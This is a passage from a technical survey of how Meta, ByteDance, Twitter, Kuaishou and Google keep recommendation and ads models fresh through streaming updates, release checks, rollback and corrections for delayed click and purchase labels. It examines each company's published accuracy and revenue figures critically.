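In *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that choosing rows by the size of their updates misses small changes that matter, such as the start of a trend. They also calculate that sending 5% of a 200-terabyte model over a common type of network connection would take more than 14 minutes. Their system instead trains on the serving machines, where processors at ByteDance were at most about 20% busy. It stores the changes to an embedding table as the product of two much smaller matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA) that developers often use to fine-tune language models. They report 0.04–0.24% higher accuracy than delta updates. That would be a large difference by Meta's standards, but they used different models and data, so we can't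 infer from this result how much accuracy Meta loses.

Matam and colleagues compared the variants fairly by testing them all on the same recorded data, with the same users and events. But the variants could not influence what those users saw, so the results leave out the feedback loop.

### Streaming each part as it changes

Delta updates still involved a lot of waiting. A model consists of thousands of tensors, which are arrays of numbers such as an embedding table or the weights of one layer. The publishing system collected updates from all of them before sending any, and the predictors could not load the result until the control software signaled them.

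Since 2024 Meta has been able to stream individual tensors as soon as the trainer updates them. The training machines send the updates directly to the predictors without waiting for instructions from the control software, which now only monitors whether the updates arrive and the predictors stay healthy. This reduced the delay to around a minute, similar to that of ByteDance's system.

Only some parts of a model benefit from this speed. Meta reports that late-stage ranking models, which make the final choice among a few candidates, can gain substantially from immediate updates to their item embeddings, while their dense parameters can be updated tens of minutes later without any loss. The 2014 design had a similar division between trees that changed every day or two and a linear layer that changed constantly. This is a reason to doubt that updating a language model every minute would achieve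 much, since nearly all of its parameters are dense. The result may not carry over, though, because Meta's models predict clicks and similar reactions, and a language model's parameters change for different reasons.

*Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an even faster system, which has run on Instagram Reels, Meta's short-video service, since late 2025. It serves an early ranking stage that must score about a thousand videos in less than a tenth of a second. There isn't enough time to compute an embedding for each video from its features, so the model looks up embeddings stored in advance.

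In the older system, a separate job streamed new embeddings with a delay of about five minutes, and a full snapshot replaced all of them every hour. The snapshot's embeddings came from a database table that was hours behind, so each full update overwrote fresh embeddings with older ones, and the videos that users saw became noticeably less recent. QuickUpdate relies on full snapshots to correct whatever the partial updates have missed, but this works only if the snapshot is fresher than what it replaces.

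The new system writes each video's embedding into a table during training and sends changes to the predictors every 15 seconds. Ninety-nine per cent of updates arrive within about 21 seconds. Training and serving now use the same table, and their results are closer. For predicting which videos the later ranking stages will select, NE used to be 12.1% worse in serving than in training and is now 1.6% worse. For predicting whether users will share a video, the gap fell from 5.2% to 3.4%.

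Views of videos less than five minutes old more than doubled in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups of users. The increase can't be credited to faster updates alone, because the new system also made other changes. In the old system, only 10–20% of videos from the last 15 minutes had a stored embedding, and the rest got a fixed low score. The new system gives every video a proper score, and its table is 50% larger. These changes may well have mattered more than reducing the delay from five minutes to 20 seconds.

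A new video can also start with the wrong embedding. Many systems use a hash function to turn each item's ID into a row number, and two items can end up sharing a row. According to *Multi-Probe Zero Collision Hash (MPZCH)* (Zhao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a new item may then inherit the embedding of an old, unrelated one, which training has to correct. Meta's newer tables reassign an expired item's row to the new item and reset both the embedding and the optimiser's record of past gradients. Without the second reset, a rule like Google's would give the new video the old one's low learning rate, and its embedding would take longer to correct.

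### Three ways to release an update

Faster delivery leaves less time to notice a bad update before it reaches everyone. Meta lets the owners of its models choose among three release procedures.

The most cautious procedure spends tens of minutes checking the model and its main metrics, including NE. Ten per cent of the predictors then load the new version and run it for 15 minutes, and the others follow if nothing goes wrong. Meta uses this procedure for full snapshots because a model's structure can change considerably from one to the next. If a bad snapshot passes the first checks but engineers catch it during the trial, it affects only a tenth of the machines. The checks and trial also delay good snapshots, which reach most users at least half an hour late.

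Owners who want faster delta updates can choose a few minutes of light checks. The update then goes to all predictors at once, or to a small group for one minute and then to the rest. This catches faults that show up immediately, such as a sudden jump in predictions, but a minute is too short to detect a small loss of accuracy.

The third procedure runs only basic checks before sending updates out in real time, and relies on quickly detecting failures and rolling back. A bad update can therefore reach every predictor before anyone notices. Meta accepts this risk because it assumes that such failures are rare and that the benefit of fresh updates outweighs the damage.

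If the 0.6% loss that Matam and colleagues measured over seven hours builds up evenly, a model that is half an hour older is roughly 0.04% less accurate. Over a full day, that loses about as much accuracy as a fault that makes NE 10% worse for six minutes. Immediate release would therefore lose less accuracy overall if such faults happened less than once a day. They would have to be rarer still if each one lasted an hour before anyone rolled it back.

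The calculation treats all errors as interchangeable, which is reasonable for small errors in click predictions. It works less well for a chatbot, because slightly improving millions of answers doesn't make up for giving dangerous medical advice in one. A measure of average quality could also look fine despite such advice, so a fast rollback would depend on someone noticing the problem.

### Finding a bad model and going back

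The automatic checks have to catch problems that don't look like ordinary software failures. Meta wrote in a July 2024 account of what it calls prediction robustness that a system can answer every request on time and still be unreliable because its predictions are wrong. Small losses of accuracy are hard to distinguish from normal changes in traffic, but they add up if nobody finds them.

Meta's main check before release is Snapshot Validator, a program that tests each new snapshot on held-out data to determine whether the snapshot can serve users. In 2024 it covered more than 90% of Meta's ads ranking models, and the company credited it with reducing snapshot corruption by 74% in two years without slowing updates. Meta doesn't define corruption or give the number of cases, so it's hard to tell how common bad snapshots still are.

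False labels in held-out data could distort this test too, so Meta also monitors the labels. Its systems look for unusual shifts and automatically stop models from learning from the affected data. This serves the same purpose as the 2014 proposal to disconnect the trainer. Separate tools monitor calibration in real time and correct it when it drifts.

Instagram also needed better monitoring of models after release. Meta's *Journey to 1000 models* (2025) reports that quality problems had gone unnoticed as the number of models grew, partly because teams had no common definition of a healthy model. A model may predict several actions at once, such as likes, comments and follows. Instagram now counts it as stable only if the NE and calibration (the ratio of predicted to observed rates) of every prediction are within a normal range. A single prediction outside that range can trigger an alert.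 Teams have since found previously unknown faults in their models.

Engineers often cause the trouble themselves when they test new versions. The slides for *Experimenting with AI-driven Systems* (Lees and Martin Montull, 2025) list model mispredictions first among the failures that Meta's ads experiments can cause. Meta runs thousands of these experiments at once. Each starts on an isolated group of machines and expands gradually while automatic health checks run. Engineers also have a "Big Red Button" for emergencies.

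Returning to an older snapshot usually helps immediately, but only temporarily. Meta warned when it introduced HawkEye, its debugging toolkit, in December 2023 that the older model's predictions get worse with time, so engineers have to find out what went wrong with the newer one. HawkEye compares the bad snapshot's weights with those of earlier, stable snapshots. Large differences suggest either bad training data or an unstable training process. HawkEye also runs the snapshot on recent data to look for extreme or invalid values inside the network, and traces them to the input features that may have caused them.

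If the data is at fault, engineers can pause the training pipeline so that the trainer doesn't keep learning from the same data and soon publish the same fault again. They may also need to return the trainer to an earlier checkpoint, since replacing the model on the predictors doesn't change the trainer's copy. Even after a complete rollback, the log still contains the impressions that the bad model chose and users' reactions to them, and later models may train on those.

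## ByteDance's Monolith: sending only the parameters that changed

In 2022, ByteDance's Monolith system (Liu et al.) was already updating served models about once a minute, two years before Meta began streaming individual tensors. Embedding tables make up most of a ranking model's size, but only a small part of each table changes in any one minute. Monolith therefore sends only the embeddings that have changed and leaves the rest of the served model unchanged.

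### A separate row for every ID

Liu and colleagues argue that hash collisions, in which two IDs share a row of an embedding table, are harmless only if all IDs are about equally common. In practice, a small group of users and items accounts for much of the data, and collisions become more frequent as new IDs arrive.

Monolith uses cuckoo hashing to avoid collisions. It keeps two tables, each with its own hash function, so every ID has one possible place in each. To add video A, the program puts it in its place in the first table. If video B was already there, B moves to its place in the second table. If that place is also taken, its occupant moves to its own place in the first table, and so on until every ID has a place. If the moves form a cycle, the program rehashes the table. Finding an embedding requires checking at most two places, however large the tables get.

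To test whether collisions matter, the engineers trained the same model twice on MovieLens, a public dataset of 25 million film ratings. In one version, every user and film had its own embedding. In the other, hashing merged some IDs, which left 7.7% fewer distinct users and 2.9% fewer distinct films. The version without collisions had a higher AUC after the first pass through the data and stayed ahead. The engineers also compared the new table with an older design on a production model with about a thousand embedding tables. The older design split each ID into two parts, looked up an embedding for each part and added the two. Each ID had a unique sum but shared both of its embeddings with many other IDs. Giving each ID its own embedding worked better here too, over many days of live traffic. Liu and colleagues published both results only as graphs.

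Giving every ID a row in the table would soon use up the memory, so Monolith limits which IDs get one. Popular IDs may occur millions of times and unpopular ones no more than ten, which is too few to learn a useful embedding. As in Google's 2013 system, an ID has to appear a set number of times before it gets a row, and a probabilistic filter excludes some of the remaining IDs. As a result, Monolith is probably slower to learn about new videos. It also deletes the rows of IDs that have been inactive for a period that engineers can set for each table, such as those of users who have left.

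Deleting a user's row removes most of what the model learned about that user, though the dense weights keep any changes from training on the user's clicks. A language model doesn't store what it learns about each person in a separate row that could be deleted.

### From a click to a changed row

A purchase may come days after the impression it has to be matched with, and the features of all the impressions from those days would not fit in memory. Monolith's joining program therefore moves features that have gone unmatched for too long to disk, and searches the disk when it finds no match in memory.

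Like Google, ByteDance trains on only some of the non-clicks, but it corrects for this when the model answers requests rather than by giving those non-clicks more weight in training. Suppose users click on 2% of impressions and the system keeps a tenth of the non-clicks. Clicks then make up 17% of the training data, and the model learns to predict a click rate of about 17%. Because the sampling has multiplied the odds of a click by ten, subtracting log 10, or about 2.3, from the model's score brings the prediction back to 2%.

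The finished examples go into a queue that feeds both online and batch training. Online training reads them straight away, while batch training starts once enough have accumulated in storage. In both cases, machines called workers compute the gradients, and parameter servers store the parameters and apply the changes.

Monolith has one set of parameter servers for training and another for serving. The training servers keep a list of the IDs whose embeddings have changed since the last transfer. About once a minute, they send those embeddings to the serving servers, which replace the old ones while they keep answering requests. Replacing the whole model at once would need twice the memory, because the old copy has to stay in use until the new one is complete.

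Liu and colleagues estimate the traffic for a minute in which 100,000 IDs change. If each ID's embedding has 1,024 four-byte numbers, it takes up about 4 kilobytes, and the whole update is about 400 megabytes. Sending that every minute requires a steady 55 megabits per second, which many home internet connections could handle. Sending a complete four-terabyte model every minute would take 10,000 times as much bandwidth.

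The 100,000 figure is only an assumption, though, and looks low for ByteDance's larger models. Yu and colleagues examined a production system at the company in which more than 10% of the embedding parameters changed within ten minutes. At that rate, a 50-terabyte table, the size they used in their tests, would require sending 500 gigabytes a minute, over a thousand times the traffic in the example.

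ByteDance updates the dense weights only once a day, when traffic is lowest. Liu and colleagues argue that these weights change much more slowly than embeddings because the optimiser's momentum averages their changes over a very large number of examples. The served model therefore combines embeddings from the last minute with dense weights up to a day old. Liu and colleagues saw no obvious loss from this mixture, though they give no measurement. Meta accepts a similar mixture with a shorter lag.

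A click can take longer than the one-minute interval between transfers to affect users, because it first has to pass through the joiner and the trainer. The *Sona Technical Report* (2026), which describes a different recommender, says that Sona's trainer sends new weights every ten minutes, but that the median time from a user's action to an updated model in service is 45 minutes. For Monolith, Liu and colleagues report only the interval between transfers.

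### Two experiments with very different results

To find out how often a model needs updating, Liu and colleagues trained one on the first five days of a seven-day Criteo click log and divided the last two days into 10, 50 or 100 pieces. They then used progressive validation in blocks: for each piece, they copied the latest parameters to a serving model, tested it on that piece and then continued training on the same piece. They also tested a batch-trained model, which was not trained after the fifth day, on the same pieces.

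| Time between updates | AUC, online training | AUC, batch training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 79.66% | 79.42% | 0.24 points |
| 1 hour | 79.78% | 79.44% | 0.34 points |
| 30 minutes | 79.80% | 79.43% | 0.37 points |

Updating every five hours gives about two-thirds of the gain from updating every half hour. Going from one hour to half an hour adds only 0.02 AUC points. That may still be worth having, since *RankMixer* (2025), a later ByteDance paper, treats an increase of 0.01 points as significant. Liu and colleagues conclude that the interval should be as short as possible, but the gains shrink quickly, and the experiment tested nothing shorter than half an hour. The experiment also copied all the parameters at every update, so it can't show whether day-old dense weights are harmless.

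The online model trained on fresher data than the batch model, but also on up to two more days of it, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of freshness. The differences between the three intervals are better evidence of that effect.

The gains were far larger in a live A/B test on one of ByteDance's ads models, where online training improved AUC over batch training by 14.0% to 18.1% on each of seven days, averaging 16%. The best result on Criteo was a relative improvement of less than 0.5%. For comparison, the new design in *RankMixer* improved the AUC of an ads model by 0.73%.

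A 16% improvement would raise an AUC of 0.70 to 0.81. Some engineers calculate such percentages only on the part of AUC above 0.5, the score for random guessing, and by that method the same 16% would raise it only to 0.73. Liu and colleagues don't say which definition they used.

More importantly, the paper also leaves out how old the batch model was and how often it was retrained. If the model had stopped learning when the test began, it should have fallen further behind during the week. But the gap was 14.4% on the first day and 15.2% on the last, with no clear trend. Perhaps the engineers retrained the batch model regularly, or perhaps it was already so out of date that another week made little difference. In the second case, we could learn very little from the test about the advantage of updating every minute over updating every day.

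Part of the difference between the two experiments may be real. New ads appear constantly on a live platform, and a model that stopped training before an ad appeared has no embedding for it. The two models in the live test also chose ads for different groups of users, so their AUCs come from different impressions.

On Criteo's data, Yu and colleagues found that a model that went without updates for an hour had an AUC 2.24% lower than one that received every change, about five times the gap that Liu and colleagues found over two days. The loss was 1.29% on ByteDance's own data and 0.19% on a third dataset, from the advertising company Avazu. Yu and colleagues started every round of training from the same first-day checkpoint. Their models had probably seen too little data by then, so any further training would have helped, whether or not the data was fresh.

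The live figures therefore don't show how valuable online training is in general. The Criteo intervals are better evidence on how often to update, and they suggest that most of the gain comes from the first few hours.

### What a crashed server costs

Monolith saves a copy of its training servers' parameters only once a day. If one of the servers fails, it restarts from the last copy and loses everything it has learned since. The engineers had expected minute-level updates to require more frequent copies, but when they lengthened the interval to a day, they saw almost no loss of quality.

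Liu and colleagues explain this with a calculation. They assume that 1,000 servers share the parameters and that each has a 0.01% chance of failing on any given day, so one fails every ten days on average. If 15 million daily users are spread evenly across the servers, each failure loses up to a day's updates for 15,000 users. They describe this as 0.01% of daily users, but 15,000 out of 15 million is 0.1%. The 0.01% figure is right only as a daily average over the ten days.

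The calculation also leaves out the videos. The failed server would hold about a thousandth of the video embeddings too, and each one affects everyone who might see that video. A video uploaded since the last copy would lose its embedding altogether. Popular videos would recover quickly because they soon collect new clicks. A bigger weakness is that the calculation assumes servers fail one at a time, when a power cut could stop many at once.

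Google's ads platform repeats a whole training cycle if any part of it fails. ByteDance can tolerate losing some recent training because each embedding affects only a few predictions. Losing part of a language model's recent training could affect every answer, but a model that changes only a few times a day can easily avoid this by saving a complete checkpoint with each update.

### BytePlus, TikTok and Douyin

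Liu and colleagues name one product that uses Monolith, BytePlus Recommend, which ByteDance sells to other businesses. The Next Platform, a trade publication, presented Monolith as the system behind ByteDance's platforms, including TikTok. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't say that TikTok uses it.

Political pressure has brought out a few more facts about TikTok's training, but hardly any are technical. Since January 2026, a joint venture with mostly American owners has run TikTok in the United States with an algorithm licensed from ByteDance. According to an announcement on the website of Silver Lake, one of the investors, the venture will "retrain, test, and update" the algorithm on US user data. In May, US senator Edward Markey (2026) complained in *Letter to TikTok USDS* that the venture had not explained which parts it would retrain, when, or whether the data would include users'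 behaviour. In July, the US Justice Department (2026) stated in a legal opinion that the venture had revised the algorithm.

For a model that trains online, "retraining" could mean starting again with empty embedding tables or continuing to train the licensed model on American clicks. In the second case, the embeddings of active users and videos would soon reflect American behaviour, but the dense weights might keep traces of their earlier training for much longer.

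Candidate generation in Douyin, ByteDance's short-video app for China, has to pick thousands of videos from billions, so it groups similar videos into clusters and searches only the most promising clusters. The older indexes took an hour or two to rebuild and stayed fixed in the meantime. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (Bin, Cui and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement that assigns videos to clusters during training and puts a new model into service every 5–10 minutes.

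The engineers' first version improved the live metrics and then gradually got worse. It used a method from image recognition whose loss function pulls each item towards the centre of its current cluster. This works for images because visual patterns rarely change. On Douyin, a cluster's meaning shifts every day and a video may soon belong in a different cluster, but the loss kept it in its current one. The engineers replaced this part of the loss with one that trains each video's embedding directly on users' responses, so that the clusters adjust to the videos. After that they saw consistent improvement.

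Bin and colleagues believe that other indexes have the same weakness, but that regular rebuilding corrects it. Continuous training had removed this correction, and the faulty version would have passed a short A/B test. Similarly, an update method for a language model might look good for several days and still damage the model over months.

Users rarely saw new and unpopular videos, so these videos rarely appeared in the training data and their cluster assignments went out of date. The engineers added a second stream that passes all candidate videos through the model with equal probability. These examples have no labels and don't change any weights, but they keep the assignments current.

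### Dense networks the size of language models

The dense networks in ByteDance's ranking models have grown much larger since Monolith. The model that *RankMixer* replaced had 16 million dense parameters, and the new one has 1.1 billion. *TokenMixer-Large* (2026) describes deployed models with 7 billion parameters for ads, 4 billion for shopping and 2 billion for live streaming. These are as large as some small language models. At two bytes per parameter, the largest takes up 14 gigabytes. Sending it every minute would take 35 times the traffic in Monolith's example.

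Larger networks also need more history to train on. For live streaming, a model with 90 million dense parameters converged after 14 days of data, while one with about 2 billion needed 60. New clicks can keep a large model up to date, but it first has to train on a long log of earlier ones.

In both of these systems, machines update the embeddings without waiting for one another but coordinate every update to the dense weights. *LONGER* (2025) describes another model for Douyin, which updates all parameters together and has no separate parameter servers. Its engineers say this reduces staleness and makes training more stable. In *HyFormer* (2026), the dense weights run one training step behind the embeddings, with no measurable loss. That lag is far shorter than Monolith's full day, so the result provides little support for Monolith's daily schedule.

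### LiveUpdate: training on the serving machines

Yu and colleagues call their system for training on the serving machines LiveUpdate. It applies LoRA by keeping the embedding table W frozen and learning a small correction to it. The embedding for item i becomes:

W[i] + A[i]B

A[i] is a short list of numbers for that item, and B is a small matrix that all items share. In tables whose embeddings had 16 numbers, three to six directions captured 80% of the variation in the gradients, so A[i] needs only three to six numbers. LiveUpdate regularly repeats this analysis and adjusts the length of A[i].

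Each machine keeps the last ten minutes of requests and their labels, and trains A and B on them with spare processor time. The machines regularly exchange the rows they have changed. If two machines have changed the same row, the version from the higher-numbered machine replaces the other. Once an hour, every machine loads a full update from the training cluster so that errors don't build up.

Storing three numbers per item would still take nearly a fifth as much memory as the original table. LiveUpdate therefore keeps corrections only for items it updates often, which reduces this to about 2%. This works because the most popular 10% of rows account for 94% of lookups. Training also competed with serving for memory and at first more than doubled the slowest response times. Giving each task its own processor cores and reusing embeddings already in memory almost eliminated the delay.

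With an update every five minutes, LiveUpdate needed three to five minutes of training per hour. On one dataset, sending every changed parameter at the same interval took more than 60 minutes per hour, so the transfers could not have kept up. In a two-hour comparison on ByteDance's data, LiveUpdate was more accurate than sending every changed parameter most of the time, even though Yu and colleagues ignored transfer times. This is surprising, because a restricted correction should have no advantage over a full update that arrives instantly. The restriction may keep the model from changing too much in response to a few minutes of clicks. The advantage shrank after about 45 minutes, as errors accumulated, and grew again after the hourly update.

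Using LoRA this way would also be attractive for language models, because the original weights stay frozen and deleting A and B undoes everything the system has learned since the last full update. But all the corrections share B, so a bad change to B affects every item that has a correction.

Yu and colleagues tested LiveUpdate on a cluster of eight machines with recorded and synthetic data, so no real users saw its recommendations. They estimate that it could raise revenue by 1.6–4.1%, but they get this figure by applying other systems' revenue-to-AUC ratios to their own offline gains.

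## Twitter's ads model: learning before the click arrives

The systems at Google, Meta and ByteDance can deploy an update within minutes or hours, but first they need a label to train on. A click may come an hour or even a day after an ad appears, and a purchase can take weeks. Engineers call this delayed feedback. As with Facebook's online joiner, they have to choose between waiting longer for responses, which makes the model staler, and accepting more false negatives, which are late responses recorded as non-responses.

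Facebook could wait for most clicks and correct for the few it missed. That works less well for conversions, the actions advertisers ultimately want, such as purchases. *Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation for Delayed Feedback Modeling via Label Correction* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2022) reports that 61% of conversions on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, came within half an hour of the click, but 9% took more than a week. In a public dataset from Criteo, 19% did.

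Twitter (now X) stopped waiting for clicks before training its video ads model. Ktena, Myana and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction*, describe the system and compare several ways of correcting the false negatives this creates. They write that even a five-minute delay in updating the model can be very damaging, but give no figures.

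### Modelling the delay

An earlier solution came from Chapelle (2014), in *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising*, who was predicting conversions that could arrive up to a month after the ad. He treated people who had not yet converted as undecided, and trained a second model to predict how long a conversion would take. If p is the chance that someone ever converts and 1/λ is the average delay, the chance of seeing no conversion after time t is:

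1 − p + p·exp(−λt)

The first part, 1 − p, covers people who never convert, and the rest covers those who will convert later. Training adjusts both models to make the observed data as likely as possible.

Suppose p is 10% and the average delay is an hour. After ten minutes without a response, the person still has an 8.6% chance of converting, so the example lowers the estimate of p only about a seventh as much as a known negative would. After five hours the chance is below 0.1%, and the example counts almost fully as a negative. After training, engineers discard the delay model and use only the predictions of p.

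The formula assumes that delays follow an exponential distribution, with short delays the most common. Ktena and colleagues found that this described Twitter's click delays reasonably well. They objected mainly to the resources the formula requires, because the system has to keep saving snapshots of examples whose outcome is still unknown, along with the time elapsed since each ad appeared.

### Every impression starts as a non-click

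Twitter's stream avoids this storage. As soon as an ad appears, the impression enters the training data as a non-click. If the user clicks later, the same impression enters again as a click, however long it took. The trainer produces a new version of the model every ten minutes.

Suppose users eventually click on 10 of 100 impressions. The stream then contains 100 non-clicks and 10 clicks, and a model trained on it learns a click rate of 10/110, or 9.1%. If b is this biased rate, the true rate p is:

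p = b / (1 − b)

The formula divides the share of clicks in the stream by the share of non-clicks, which here gives 0.091/0.909, or 10%. Every impression contributed exactly one non-click, so the result is the number of clicks per impression.

The bias grows with the click rate. A true rate of 1% appears as 0.99%, but a true rate of 50% appears as 33%. This doesn't change the order of the ads by click rate, but it can affect the auction. The two yarn shops' click chances of 15.3% and 10.4% would become 13.3% and 9.4%. With the same bids, the second shop would still win but pay $1.41 per click instead of $1.47.

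Ktena and colleagues tested three corrections. The simplest, fake negative calibration, trains the model on the biased stream with the ordinary log loss, then converts each prediction b to b/(1 − b).

Fake negative weighting corrects the training instead. It multiplies the loss on each click by 1 + p and the loss on each non-click by (1 − p)(1 + p), where p is the true click rate. In the example, the 10 clicks get a total weight of 11 and the 100 non-clicks a total weight of 99, so clicks make up 10% of the weighted data. The true rate is unknown, so the system uses the model's current prediction for p. If that prediction is only 5%, the weighted click rate is about 9.5%, which pushes the prediction up. The engineers proved that the average update always moves the prediction towards the true rate.

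The third method, positive-unlabelled loss, takes a second step whenever a click arrives, to undo the earlier update that treated the example as a non-click. If the model predicts an 11.9% chance of a click, the click normally gives an active feature a gradient of −0.881. Undoing the non-click adds −0.119, for a total of −1. The total stays at −1 even when the prediction is close to 100%, so a network that can memorise individual clicks may keep raising their scores without limit.

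### A 55% increase in revenue

For the main offline test, the engineers trained on four days of Twitter data and tested on 7 million video ads from the following day. The training set contained 668 million video ads after they discarded most of the non-clicks. They waited up to nine hours for clicks on the test ads so that the test labels would be nearly complete. They tried a logistic regression and a neural network offline, then tested the network on live traffic, with each version serving 1% of traffic for a week.

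In the table, accuracy is the percentage by which a model's log loss is lower than the log loss from always predicting the average click rate. A score of 13.6 means a normalized entropy of 0.864. Revenue is per thousand ad requests, scaled so that the uncorrected model's revenue is 100.

| Method | Logistic regression, offline | Neural network, offline | Neural network, live | Live revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
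| Log loss, uncorrected | 5.48 | 7.81 | 7.68 | 100 |
| Chapelle's delay model | 10.59 | 12.11 | not tested | not tested |
| Positive-unlabelled loss | 10.65 | 13.57 | 12.27 | 137 |
| Fake negative weighting | 11.30 | 13.54 | 13.39 | 155 |
| Fake negative calibration | 12.41 | 13.58 | 13.37 | 154 |

The positive-unlabelled loss was among the best methods offline, but it diverged after two days of live training, and its live results come from before that. It had not diverged in an offline test on four days of stored data.

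The other two corrections raised revenue by about 55%. The click rate on paid ads also rose, by 23%, which suggests that the extra revenue didn't come only from showing more ads. But the experiment ignored advertisers' budgets when choosing ads, so some of the gain might disappear once budgets ran out. More importantly, none of the live models waited for labels. The 55% therefore measures the harm done by uncorrected false negatives, and we can't tell from it whether correcting them works better than waiting an hour.

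The size of the gain is also puzzling if clicks are rare, because the correction hardly changes low click rates. Ktena and colleagues write that users click on only a small fraction of ads, but their published losses imply a baseline log loss of about 0.644. Always predicting the average click rate gives that loss when about a third of the test examples are positive. At that rate, the uncorrected stream would show 25% instead of 33%, a large error. If the live traffic was similar, this would help explain the size of the gain, and a platform with a 1% click rate should expect a much smaller one.

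The correction may not account for all of the offline gain either. For logistic regression, the area under the precision-recall curve was 0.560 without calibration and 0.581 with it. That measure depends only on the order of predictions, which calibration can't change, so something else, perhaps the training data, must have differed between the two models. On the Criteo data, the engineers trained the log loss model without the added false negatives, and it did almost exactly as well as the calibrated model.

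### When the correction fails

The formula b/(1 − b) assumes that the clicks and non-clicks in the stream come from the same mix of impressions. This is true when traffic is steady. But suppose all clicks arrive an hour late, the click rate is 10%, and the number of impressions doubles from 100 in the first hour to 200 in the second. During the second hour, the stream contains 200 non-clicks and 10 clicks from the first hour, so the formula gives 5% instead of 10%. For a new ad, it gives zero for the whole first hour. The formula corrects for the extra non-clicks, but not for clicks that haven't arrived yet.

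The error is small if most clicks come quickly. But Twitter trains continuously because its traffic keeps changing, and the assumption is least reliable when traffic changes. The engineers acknowledge that the model always trains on a false negative before the click that corrects it, and they suggest weights that depend on elapsed time as future work.

*Real Negatives Matter* (Gu, Sheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2021) replayed the Criteo data hour by hour and got mixed results with Twitter's methods. The uncorrected stream gave a log loss of 0.430. Weighting lowered it to 0.401, close to the 0.389 of a model trained with every future conversion already labeled, but calibration raised it to 0.466. Calibration may have done worse because b/(1 − b) magnifies errors in high predictions. If b rises from 0.40 to 0.45, the corrected estimate jumps from 0.67 to 0.82. The true b can't exceed 0.5,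 but a network's estimate of it can, and the corrected "probability" is then greater than 1. On Taobao data, calibration helped, though less than weighting.

Gu and colleagues also point out that people who convert appear twice in Twitter's stream while everyone else appears once, so the training data contains too many users of the kind who convert. They fix this by entering non-converters a second time, once the deadline for a conversion has passed. For 100 impressions and 10 conversions, the stream then has 190 negatives and 10 positives, and doubling the observed 5% gives the true rate of 10%. This change alone lowered the log loss of the calibration method from 0.466 to 0.410. In a live test, their full method, which also waits briefly before assigning the first label, raised the conversion rate by 8.5% over a model trained only on earlier data. Part of that gain probably came from training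 on newer data.

Purchases can also break the rule that each impression returns to the stream at most once. In *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of sampled Taobao ad clicks that led to a purchase led to more than one. If each purchase entered the stream as a new positive, the formula would estimate purchases per click instead of the chance that a click leads to a purchase.

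A refund causes the opposite problem, because a positive label becomes negative again. In *Modeling Cascaded Delay Feedback for Online Net Conversion Rate Prediction*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested two ways of predicting purchases that customers keep. A model that predicted them directly overestimated their number by 24%. Predicting purchases and refunds separately and combining the results reduced the overestimate to 4%.

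Late labels would cause another problem for a language model trained by reinforcement learning, for instance on long coding tasks. A purchase that arrives after a week is still a valid label for the original impression, and so is a reaction to a week-old answer for that answer. But if the model has changed since then, the answer is no longer on-policy data.

### Purchases that arrive weeks later

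Waiting for complete labels hurts performance even when the model trains every day. On the Taobao sample, Li and colleagues compared a model that waited seven days for the final value of each click's purchases with one that trained on each purchase as it came in. The model that didn't wait had a higher AUC (0.8165 versus 0.8055), even though its labels were often far too low because immediate purchases made up only about 40% of the final value. Most current systems therefore use early labels and try to estimate what is missing.

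Meta splits the prediction by time. For one of its ads models, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Interpolation*, report a conversion rate of 15.7% after one day and 18.0% after seven. The model makes one prediction for the first day, which it can learn from day-old labels, and another for days two to seven, for people who have not converted by then. On average the second probability is about 2.7%, and the two combine as follows:

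15.7% + (100% − 15.7%) × 2.7% = 18.0%

Only the second prediction has to wait a week for its labels. In an offline test, the seven-day predictions had a normalized entropy 0.3% worse than those of an identical model that received every label immediately, which is impossible in practice. That loss is noticeable by Meta's standards, but for this model, 87% of the week's conversions come on the first day.

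Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, updates its model every hour but counts purchases made up to 30 days after a click. *TWICE* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which combines a short wait with a delay model like Chapelle's. For example, the main model might predict that 1% of clicks will lead to a purchase within 30 days, and the delay model that 60% of those purchases will come in the first hour. The system multiplies the two to get 0.6%, and trains the main model by comparing this with the purchases made in that hour. Later purchases train only the delay model. When the engineers also used later purchases to train the main model, its AUC fell by 0.003.

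The delay model has to allow for changes in traffic, which also undermine Twitter's formula. If a campaign began three days ago, every purchase so far has come within three days of the click, so a simple average would underestimate how long its customers take to buy. Kuaishou's system therefore records when past clicks occurred and how likely each was to lead to a purchase. When a purchase arrives, training accounts for how many purchases the system could have expected from clicks of each age.

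The engineers tested this on 10% of traffic for eight days, then waited until every click was at least 30 days old. Revenue rose by 1.9% and conversions by 2.1%, and the ratio of predicted to observed conversions improved from 0.961 to 0.990. These gains are much smaller than Twitter's, but the existing model already corrected for delays, whereas Twitter's comparison model did not. Preparing the data and training now take 29 minutes instead of 24, which still fits within the hourly schedule. Kuaishou has since deployed the system to all its traffic.

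## Outages and diverging training at Google and YouTube

Twitter's engineers knew about the false non-clicks in their labels because they had put them there themselves, but most faults in a training pipeline are unexpected. Google's engineers write a postmortem, an analysis of what went wrong, after each serious outage, and over the years they have written enough of them to count how often each cause occurs.

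### What breaks in a training pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) draws on almost 15 years of experience to review outages in one of Google's largest and oldest continuous training pipelines. It was probably an advertising pipeline, since both men had worked on ads models. They classified the outages by whether machine learning (ML) was the cause, and by whether they happened because the pipeline was distributed, meaning spread over many machines that have to coordinate. Most of the outages were not specific to ML.

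Their published abstract gives no numbers. According to *data distribution shifts and monitoring* (2022), lecture notes for a Stanford course, the review covered 96 outages, and 60 of them had causes not directly related to machine learning. These were typically errors in the program that schedules the pipeline's jobs or in joining data from several sources. But in the 2021 talk *Demystifying ML in Production*, McGlohon, another Google engineer, reports from the same review that 30% of outages were "inherent to ML" and 40% "inherent to distributed systems".

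These figures don't quite match, because 60 out of 96 outages leaves 37.5% for machine learning. Perhaps a few outages involved machine learning without being inherent to it. McGlohon's percentages also leave at least 30% of outages in neither group. By both accounts, machine learning caused roughly a third of the outages.

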